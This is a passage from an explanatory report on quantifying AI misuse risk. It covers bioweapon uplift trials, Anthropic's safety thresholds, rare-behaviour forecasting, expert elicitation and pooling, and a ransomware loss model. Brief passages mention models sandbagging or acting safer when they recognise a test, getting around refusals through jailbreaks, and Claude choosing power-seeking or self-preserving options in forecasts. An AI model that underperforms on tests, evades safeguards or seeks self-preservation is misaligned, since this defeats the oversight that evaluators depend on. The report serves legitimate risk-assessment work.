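The 95% interval for the effect of AI on completing the core tasks runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. Hong and colleagues designed the trial around a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of 21.6 points. Specialists and superforecasters surveyed for a companion study expected a rise from 12% to 27%, or 15 points. Both gains are far above the interval. The 10-point gain in Righetti's epidemic scenario is also above it, but that scenario concerned a different population (graduates) and a harder task (making a complete pathogen).

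A doubling of the success rate is well inside the interval. Using the baseline success rate that best fits each hypothesis, the nine observed completions are only about 2.6 times as probable if AI has no effect as if it doubles success, and about 7 times as probable as if it triples success. Someone who initially thought no effect and a doubling equally likely would now give them probabilities of 72% and 28%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A doubled success rate would matter a great deal to a risk estimate, since twice as many capable attackers could mean twice as many attacks.

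The success rates do not carry over to real attackers. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, and Hong and colleagues had simplified some tasks. But participants also had only eight weeks, could not ask anyone for help and were not allowed to study at home.

The trial also does not settle the question for later models. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants only in August, and users have had more practice with AI since. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic (2026), which supported the trial, says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The upper limit of 6.9 points applies to mid-2025 models used by these novices. Applying it to a model from late 2026 would require assuming that a year of progress had added little.

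The contrast with the VCT is more lasting evidence. Both studies used the same generation of models, so better models cannot explain why novices with AI scored five times as high on the questions but no better on the core laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise wrong answers or did not know what to ask next. Models often gave wrong answers about DNA assembly, and people who used AI more did no better at cell culture. Novices with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

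How long this gap will last depends on its cause, and the trial does not distinguish between two possible causes. Better models and more practice could close the gap quickly if novices mainly struggled to get good answers, but text alone would help less if they mainly lacked hands-on skill.

### Misuse by real users

Evidence from real users does not depend on the artificial setting of a test. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, according to the radio station WDBO, someone asked Anthropic's Claude model to help make a virus more harmful.

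Such cases show that some people try, which no trial can establish. But Anthropic selected notable and novel cases, so they cannot be used to estimate how often people try. Anthropic also cannot count attempts it fails to notice, and its *Improving Fable 5's Biology Safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The number of detected attempts is at best a lower limit on the total, and it does not show how many could have succeeded.

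### Ruling out a dangerous ability

In rule-out testing, a developer adds safeguards once it can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, rather than waiting for proof that the model is dangerous. Evaluators often use tests that are easier than the real task, because a model that fails the easier test probably can't do the real task.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a failed test, that the prior probability that the model has the ability is 30%, but that this test is easy. A model with the ability would pass 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. A failure would lower the probability to about 5%, while a pass would raise it only to (0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7), or about 40%. A developer might reasonably add safeguards at 40%, but the model would still probably lack the ability.

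Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a decision of this kind. The relevant capability threshold in the company's policy covered models able to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it would require AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which consist of stronger protection against theft of the model and safeguards against misuse. These safeguards include classifiers, separate AI models that block dangerous exchanges.

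In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these protections, although it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

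Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the lower ASL-2 standard. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, lists ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4 from Anthropic's trial. Zhang and colleagues describe the trial as one factor in the ASL-3 decision for Opus 4. That decision implied that the probability of a dangerous ability was too high to ignore, but it was neither a finding that Opus 4 had the ability nor a forecast of an attack.

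When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and Anthropic revised it in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new text, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon to reach the threshold.

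Anthropic calls the change a clarification. However, a model that greatly helped an expert team but could not replace such specialists might cross the old threshold and not the new one. Verdicts from before and after May 2026 are therefore not directly comparable.

A model can also cross a capability threshold without posing a high risk. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, yet the company rated the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible" with safeguards in place. That rating depends on the safeguards running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026, which no capability test would have revealed.

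For CB-2, Anthropic still makes the rule-out argument, but the argument now depends mostly on human judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that the argument for that model rested mainly on red-teaming, in which the model failed to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. This evidence is weaker if the red-teamers were unable to draw out the model's best work.

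### Scores that are too low or too high

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best work, and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some evaluations had omitted basic techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in steps, and best-of-N, which takes several answers and keeps the best (Anthropic 2026, online log of policy changes). If a model solves a task 10% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An attacker who can recognise the successful attempt therefore has a much more capable tool than the 10% score suggests. Anthropic thought the omissions were unlikely to have caused a substantial underestimate.

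Refusals can have the same effect. On their long virology task, Zhang and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as a useless answer. That is a reasonable way to measure the model as released, but someone who got around the refusal could use whatever ability the model had. Nearly 90% of their participants with AI reported no difficulty with safeguards.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, or behave more safely than it would in use. These possibilities make a failed test weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, and a safe answer weaker evidence that it would refuse a real attacker. More questions of the same kind would not fix either problem, because the model could recognise those too.

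Other errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. Choosing from a list of statements is easier than solving an open problem. Some questions also leak, and a few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found benchmark questions posted in full online. A benchmark becomes saturated when nearly every new model gets close to the top score. A pass is then almost equally likely whether or not the model has the dangerous ability, so it barely changes the estimate. A saturated test can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, because it cannot measure further improvement.

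Specialists disagree about which kind of error is more serious in biology. Many assessments assume that weapons work requires tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that this assumption and inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

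The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI succeeded at cell culture, which supposedly relies on tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected a much lower success rate. But few people in either group completed all the core tasks, so success at one skill was a poor predictor of success at the whole sequence.

### Predicting rare behaviour from a small sample

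A test can also miss a dangerous behaviour because it is too short. If all 1,000 answers in a test are safe, the rule of three puts the rate of dangerous answers below about 0.3%. A million similar requests could still produce up to about 3,000 dangerous answers, and widely used models handle billions of requests a day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from the same 1,000 requests. A model's answers vary when someone repeats a request, so each request has an elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A request with a p of 0.001 will almost always look safe in one try, but it is more worrying than a request with a p of one in a billion. Jones and colleagues measure how close each safe outcome came to a failure, as nuclear analysts do when they study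 precursors.

They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one request in n exceeds, and ψ(n) the corresponding score. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, suggests that for large n these scores lie close to a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to a larger n. Because a is negative, −ln Q(n) shrinks along this line by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

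For example, suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, Q(10,000) is 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, and Q(100,000) is about 1.7%. A tester who tried each of 1,000 requests once would probably see nothing wrong, but the worst of 100,000 requests would be expected to work about one time in 60.

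To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000, this rose to 86%.

Some forecasts missed by much more. The average error across all these forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the data. The new method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the simpler method's 72%, which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

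Even if no single request is very risky, many small probabilities can add up. The chance of at least one dangerous answer to n requests is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a behavior has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each of a million requests, the chance that it occurs at least once is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this overall chance from 1,000 test requests, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. They also forecast how often Claude would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice missed by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

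These experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, far less than the step from a laboratory test to billions of requests. Most of the misuse forecasts estimated the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful text, which is easier to calculate than the probability that it would produce any answer useful to an attacker. The method also assumes that future requests resemble those in the test, but attackers change their wording until something works.

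Even an accurate forecast of a model's dangerous answers does not predict how much harm will follow, because people with access to the model may still fail at the practical work. In the laboratory trial, 73 of the 77 people in the AI group did not complete the core tasks, even though they could use models without safety filters for eight weeks.

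## Asking experts and forecasters

Estimators ask experts about quantities that tests don't measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how many of them the police would stop in time. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities and ranges from experts. The structure is needed because people in an ordinary meeting tend to settle near the view of whoever speaks first or has the highest rank.

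### How a panel works

An organiser must first decide whom to ask. Specialists know the subject, but people who have spent their careers studying a danger may be more inclined than others to think it large. Superforecasters know less about the subject but have more practice with probabilities. Many organisers recruit both and report their answers separately. To review the epidemic model in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti looked for six specialists whose published views differed. The Forecasting Research Institute then recommended five superforecasters based on the quality of their earlier answers, and Righetti did not know their views beforehand.

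In the Delphi method, panellists answer in writing over several rounds instead of meeting. In each round, they give estimates and reasons anonymously, read what the others wrote, and may revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 AI experts in late 2025. They chose the method partly because it lets experts learn from each other without deferring to status. The method also removes disagreements caused only by people reading a definition differently.

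The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also has people answer privately, but it adds an open discussion between two rounds and does not require the panel to agree. It is best known for its four-part question. Asked how many novices out of 100 would finish a laboratory task, a panellist gives:

1. the lowest plausible number
2. the highest plausible number
3. a best guess
4. a percentage confidence that the true number lies between the lowest and the highest

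Asking for the extremes first makes people consider how they could be wrong before they commit to one number. The organiser uses the confidence figure to convert everyone's range to the same confidence level. Suppose a panellist gives a lowest value of 5, a highest of 35 and a best guess of 15, with 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, the organiser multiplies each extreme's distance from the best guess by 90/60, which gives 0 to 45. Organisers usually drop the confidence question when asking for the probability of a one-off event, because no outcome could show whether the range contained the true probability.

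Experts in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* gave a smallest, most likely and largest value, which the organisers turned into a triangular distribution. For example, an answer of 10, 30 and 50 produces a distribution that peaks at 30 and gives no probability to anything below 10 or above 50. That breaks Cromwell's rule for a single expert, but averaging several experts' distributions gives some probability to any value within at least one expert's range.

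After the first round, panellists see each other's answers and reasons, then answer again. Righetti also told panellists about clear errors and inconsistencies in their own answers. Answers usually move closer together in the second round. This may be because panellists learned something or because they were reluctant to stand out, so a careful organiser publishes the spread of answers from both rounds.

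### Turning many answers into one

The method for combining experts' answers can matter as much as the choice of experts. If five experts put the annual probability of some epidemic at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 5% and 20%, the median is 0.3%, while the mean is about 5.1%, roughly 17 times as high.

| Pooling rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.95% |
| Performance weights | 2.1% |
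| Simple mean | 5.1% |

A regulator with a limit of 1% a year would accept this risk under the first two rules and reject it under the others, although the experts' answers are the same under every rule.

The median is the middle answer, so it would still be 0.3% if the highest answer were 90%. This limits the influence of people who misread the question, as Righetti suspected some survey respondents had when they gave extremely high figures for how many people would attempt an attack. But it also limits the influence of a well-informed minority.

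To pool odds, the organiser converts each probability p to p/(1 − p), multiplies the n results together, takes the nth root and converts back:

odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), p = odds / (1 + odds)

This rule gives a tenfold difference between small probabilities the same weight in either direction. A single answer of exactly zero makes the pooled answer zero, whatever the other experts say. "Mean of odds" can also refer to the ordinary arithmetic mean, which here would give 5.8%, so a report has to specify which mean it used.

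The statistician Roger Cooke devised performance weights, which depend on how well panellists answer extra questions to which the organiser already knows the answers. Panellists score well if their ranges are narrow enough to be useful and contain the true values about as often as they said they would. Those who score too low can receive zero weight. The table assumes that the expert who said 0.2% earned 60% of the weight and the one who said 5% earned 40%. The extra questions concern ordinary quantities, and skill at answering them may not carry over to catastrophes with a chance of one in a thousand.

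The simple mean depends heavily on the highest answer, which contributes four of the 5.1 points here. This dependence is sometimes appropriate. If exactly one of the five experts is right and nobody can tell which, each has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the mean is the probability to act on. The median better describes what a typical panellist thinks. Readers may need either, so the most useful thing an organiser can publish is the full list of answers.

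### The epidemic survey

Williams and colleagues used a panel of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to link AI abilities to epidemic risk. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 59% of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone and 17% in laboratory biology alone. The superforecasters were chosen for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

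Everyone estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026.

| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

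The superforecasters' results were similar.

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. A world in which half of non-experts could make influenza sounds far more dangerous than one in which AI does well on a written test, yet the experts' median risk estimate for it is slightly lower. Perhaps the experts took the test result as a sign of much wider abilities, or they may have raised their estimates by a factor of four or five for anything that sounded serious. Either way, the estimates are better evidence that experts expect AI to raise the risk than of how much each ability would raise it.

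The safeguards in the last row remove nearly 90% of the increase. They combine measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) with a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The experts also considered a requirement to keep the most capable models proprietary. The 0.4% is therefore weak evidence about the risk if equally capable models are free to download, because a user with a copy can remove its restrictions.

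Most participants expected AI to reach the VCT threshold only after 2030. Working with the testing group SecureBio, the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. The experts' forecast should not necessarily have become 1.5% as a result, because a conditional forecast is a guess about how one would react to news, and the news can also change one's opinion of the test. Someone who thought that only a very dangerous model could match the virologists might decide that the test was easier than it looked after an ordinary commercial product matched them.

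A later survey suggests that something like this happened. Some months after o3 had met the condition, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about 2028. The median forecast was again 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the panel was different and the question was slightly broader (it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage), but a fivefold rise should still have been visible.

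The forecasters also disagreed widely around the median. A quarter of the 77 put the probability at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. Those figures differ by a factor of 200, while the median expert in the first survey raised the estimate only fivefold to account for AI.

Three months later, Parry and colleagues showed the panel the results of the laboratory trial, in which AI had helped less than most had expected. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The panel also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. That fivefold difference raised the median forecast only from 0.3% to 0.7%, presumably because most people who could make a virus would never want to.

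The forecasts for these hypothetical trials were much closer together in the second round. By then, the panelists had seen both the real results and each other's forecasts, and either could have caused the convergence.

### From a laboratory result to an annual risk

Asking directly for the probability of an epidemic leaves each expert to combine the steps in private. Righetti's model sets them out. It covers only "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and it defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The model multiplies six quantities:

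expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the money to try, L is the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of that group who could also get materials and avoid detection. (Some of Righetti's tables label O as the share "caught or stopped", but the calculation uses it as a success rate.) R is the share who would try in a given year, E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

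The table shows Righetti's central values for three groups. The value after an arrow applies if AI passes both thresholds in his scenario: an extra 10% of graduates can make influenza, and their AI-assisted attack plans get a satisfactory rating from a panel of judges.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
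| L | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per year (A × L × O × R) | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.001 → 0.010 |

The last row adds up to about 0.008 attacks a year without the new AI abilities and 0.057 with them. Righetti sets E at 20% in both cases, which gives annual probabilities of about 0.16% and 1.1%. His own figures of 0.15% and 1.05% differ slightly because they come from 100,000 simulations in which each quantity varies across its range.

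PhDs account for about three-quarters of the attacks before AI passes the thresholds, and graduates account for 60% afterwards. Nearly half of the increase in annual probability depends on Righetti's assumption that twice as many graduates and others would try, because an easier attack is more attractive. Without this increase in R, the probability would rise only to about 0.7%. No laboratory trial measures this change in motivation. Passing the attack-planning threshold changes no number in the table, because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would roughly cancel out the lower ability of the extra people who get that far.

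The evidence for R is particularly thin. Righetti compared R with past attempts at chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism, which suggest about 0.01 per million graduates per year, and with publicly listed plots against American presidents, which suggest about 0.1. Survey answers for graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100. Public records may also miss most attempts. They contain only about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti the true number was above ten a year.

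L also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates from terrorist case studies and other evidence that about 16% of those who put in one month of effort would continue for six months, and about 8% for a year. AI that helped only the most persistent would therefore add few attackers.

The reviewers' medians were somewhat lower than Righetti's, rising from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. The reviewers had read a draft with his estimates and reasoning before giving their own, so their answers support his less than they seem to. He acknowledges that the draft may have anchored them. Individual answers varied so much that some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. The typical range also widened with each step, from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to 100 for the probability of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

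GovAI has published two sets of headline figures. The web summary of *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, the same as the reviewers' medians, and estimates the harm at about 10,000 deaths or $120 billion a year. The figures used here come from the full report, which cites work from September 2025 and appears to be the later version. The full report estimates 12,000 additional deaths a year, valued at $100 billion.

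Those figures are medians of the simulations. The 90% range for the annual probability runs from 0.02% to 1.4% at the start and from 0.15% to about 13% afterwards. Someone who wants a single probability should use the mean, which is well above the median because the distribution is skewed toward high values. If the results are roughly log-normal, the means are about 0.35% and 2.6%. For the same reason, mean annual deaths would be about four times the published figures of 2,000 and 14,000.

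The model's 0.15% and the survey's 0.3% are not directly comparable. The model leaves out states and larger groups, which lowers its figure, but counts epidemics a tenth as deadly as those in the survey, which raises it. The model also helps people find where they disagree. Two people who give 0.1% and 1% can compare their values for each quantity and may find that they agree about the laboratory work and differ only on how many people would try.

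### Why broad estimates differ so much

Forecasts of AI catastrophe in general are even further apart. Saeri and colleagues report a 21% chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks over five years. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The same article introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which uses AI models as forecasters and gives a figure of 0.47%.

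| Forecast | Event | Who answered, and pooling rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, late 2025 to late 2030 | AI experts; mean | 21% |
| LEAP | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, by 2030 | AI experts; median | 0.3% |
| AIRO | AI is the proximate cause of the deaths of at least 10% of humanity, by the end of 2030 | Four AI models; median | 0.47% |

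Much of the 70-fold gap between the first two rows comes from their different thresholds for harm. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's experts gave a median 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. In the same survey, the same panel's median for the deaths of a tenth of humanity by that year was 2%, lower by a factor of about 30.

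That smaller event allows a closer comparison with the 21%. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 if it happens at all, which implies an overall chance of about 16% (a quarter of 62%). LEAP's question has a far lower bar for deaths and covers every kind of AI-driven event, so some gap would remain on a common definition, but it would be far smaller than 70-fold.

The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the human one. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti uses, $100 billion is equivalent to about 11,000 deaths, far fewer than a million. An expert thinking of an expensive cyberattack and another thinking of a pandemic could both answer 21% even if they disagreed about how likely each event was. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level of their scale may not be equivalent.

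The estimates also differ because the studies pool answers differently. Saeri and colleagues report means, while LEAP and AIRO report medians. In the example of the five experts, that choice alone changed the answer from 0.3% to 5.1%. The 95% interval around the survey's 21% mean, 15.1% to 27.5%, describes the precision of that mean, and individual experts' estimates may lie far outside it.

The form of the question may also have raised the 21%. Experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. People dividing probability among categories tend to favour equal shares, which here would put 20% on the catastrophic level. The experts did distinguish between risks, so this tendency cannot be the whole explanation, but a yes-or-no question about catastrophe alone might well have produced a lower number.

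The 21% is also a conditional forecast, which assumes that governments and organisations continue as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. With "pragmatic" measures, the mean fell to 12%. The LEAP figure of 0.3% has no such condition, but it falls to 0.08% when the panel assumes slow AI progress and rises to 1% when the panel assumes rapid progress.

Estimates can also depend on who is on the panel. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate severity only for risks within their own expertise, so the 21% comes from people who work on weapons or cyberattacks. In the 2022 tournament that produced the extinction forecasts, superforecasters and domain experts disagreed about the risk of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts their forecasts for the years to 2030 into annual rates of 0.04% for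 superforecasters and 0.18% for domain experts. The two groups were closer on the risk of a catastrophe from natural pathogens, where history offers some guidance. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports medians of 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for biorisk experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) replaces the human panel with four leading models. Every week, the models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with a short rationale, and the dashboard shows the median. At its launch in September 2026, the models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Fatigue doesn't limit models, so they can answer the same questions for many dates and thresholds and repeat the exercise when the news changes.

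AIRO's 0.47% is close to LEAP's 0.3%, but this is limited confirmation because models that search the web can find LEAP's published results. All four models were also trained on much of the same human writing, so they may share its errors. Their forecasts differ more for longer periods. For 2050, they range from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%, three times the LEAP experts' 2%.

Some disagreement remains even when everyone answers the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The mean of the two is about 10% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%, but neither figure represents either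 group's view. The participants instead looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

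## Building a risk model: AI-assisted cyberattacks

Righetti's epidemic model depends on a guess about how many people would try to start an epidemic. Cybercrime leaves far more evidence, so a cyber model is a better place to see how such a calculation works and where it can go wrong. SaferAI's method, which Murray and colleagues also intend for biological and loss-of-control risks, has six steps:

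1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers with little or no help from AI.
4. Choose test scores that indicate how much an AI model could help.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at different scores.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution of annual losses.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied these steps to nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states. They favoured attacks that were realistic, had been common in the past and seemed likely to get worse with AI. Because of that last criterion, the scenarios can't show how often AI helps across cybercrime as a whole.

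### Ransomware against smaller firms

The scenario that Murray and colleagues document most fully is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers are gangs of about ten people who also steal data and threaten to publish it. Their targets are firms with 75 to 250 employees. The model multiplies four factors:

expected annual loss = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

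| Factor, without AI | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Actors (gangs) | 10 | 1–40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75–500 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | Separate ranges for each step |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000–$1.5 million |
| Ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000–$400,000 |

The ransom figure assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. With total damage rounded to $0.8 million, the result is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

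Nobody keeps a register of such gangs, so Murray and colleagues estimated their number by narrowing down a larger group. They assumed that about 700 crews rent ransomware from its developers. They took about 200 of these to be ten-person gangs, 80 of the 200 to target firms of this size, and 32 of the 80 to both lock and steal data. They estimated that about 10 of the 32 would break in by the route the scenario specifies. Each of these fractions is uncertain, so the final range is 1 to 40 gangs.

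Murray and colleagues settled on 200 attempts a year, after three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400. The 350 came from dividing an estimated 35 successes per gang by an assumed success rate of about 10%. At the 6.4% that the model uses, the same successes would imply about 550 attempts. Evidence about successful attacks constrains the product of the number of attempts and the success rate, so someone who revises one should usually revise the other.

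The probability of success is itself a product. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so for steps s₁ to sₙ:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each term is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The table below groups the nine uncertain steps into four stages.

| Stage | Probability, given success so far |
|---|---|
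| Getting in and running software | 30% |
| Gaining control of enough of the network | 38.7% |
| Collecting and removing data | 68.9% |
| Locking the victim's files | 80% |

Conditioning each step on the earlier ones matters because success at one step is a sign of weak defences, which make the next step easier. Suppose two steps each succeed in half of all firms. If they were independent, both would succeed in 25% of firms. But if the second step succeeds in 90% of the firms where the first does, both succeed in 45%. Murray and colleagues asked experts to condition each step only on the one before it. This shortcut works if an attacker can complete a step only after completing all the earlier ones.

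They also checked the model against a figure they had not used to build it. Their estimates imply a ransom income of about $2.1 million per gang, or $210,000 per member before costs. If every ransomware criminal earned as much, total payments would be about $600 million a year. The analytics company Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The check supports the order of magnitude for ransoms, but recovery costs make up four-fifths of the modelled damage, and ransom payments are little help in estimating them.

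### Connecting test scores to risk

To add AI, Murray and colleagues represent the scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity. An arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first. The network starts with an AI model's results on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 flaws found in real software. Arrows run from these results to the number of gangs, the number of attempts, the steps of the attack and the damage.

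Entering a higher score changes many of these quantities at once. This captures one important kind of dependence, since an AI model that can help with one step can probably help with others. The user can also enter a distribution of scores if the AI model's ability is uncertain.

Some of the links are weak. For example, the network uses Cybench to predict ransom size, although neither benchmark tests persuasion or negotiation. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that ransom size may have little to do with either benchmark.

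Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how the quantities would change, and nine agreed to take part. The panel followed the IDEA protocol and worked only on the ransomware scenario for smaller firms. Each expert still had to give 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, with a range and a rationale for each. To limit the work, the researchers skipped any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. This omission has little effect, because raising a probability from 85% to 100% increases the total by less than a fifth.

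The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

### From ranges to a distribution of losses

Each expert's answer has to become a probability distribution before a computer can combine it with the others. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and can lean either way. For quantities they use a PERT distribution, a version of the beta with a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is:

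mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the number of gangs were certain to lie between 1 and 40 and most likely to be 10, the mean would be (1 + 40 + 40) / 6, or 13.5. It exceeds 10 because the range extends much further above the most likely value than below it. (In the real model, 1 and 40 are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the fitted limits lie further out.)

A Monte Carlo simulation then repeats the calculation many times with random inputs. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Murray and colleagues used 100,000 runs. Taking all the values in a run from the same expert preserves patterns such as one person's general pessimism, which would disappear if each factor came from a different expert.

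A small invented example shows why the simulation is necessary. Suppose that each factor has three equally likely values:

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Mean |
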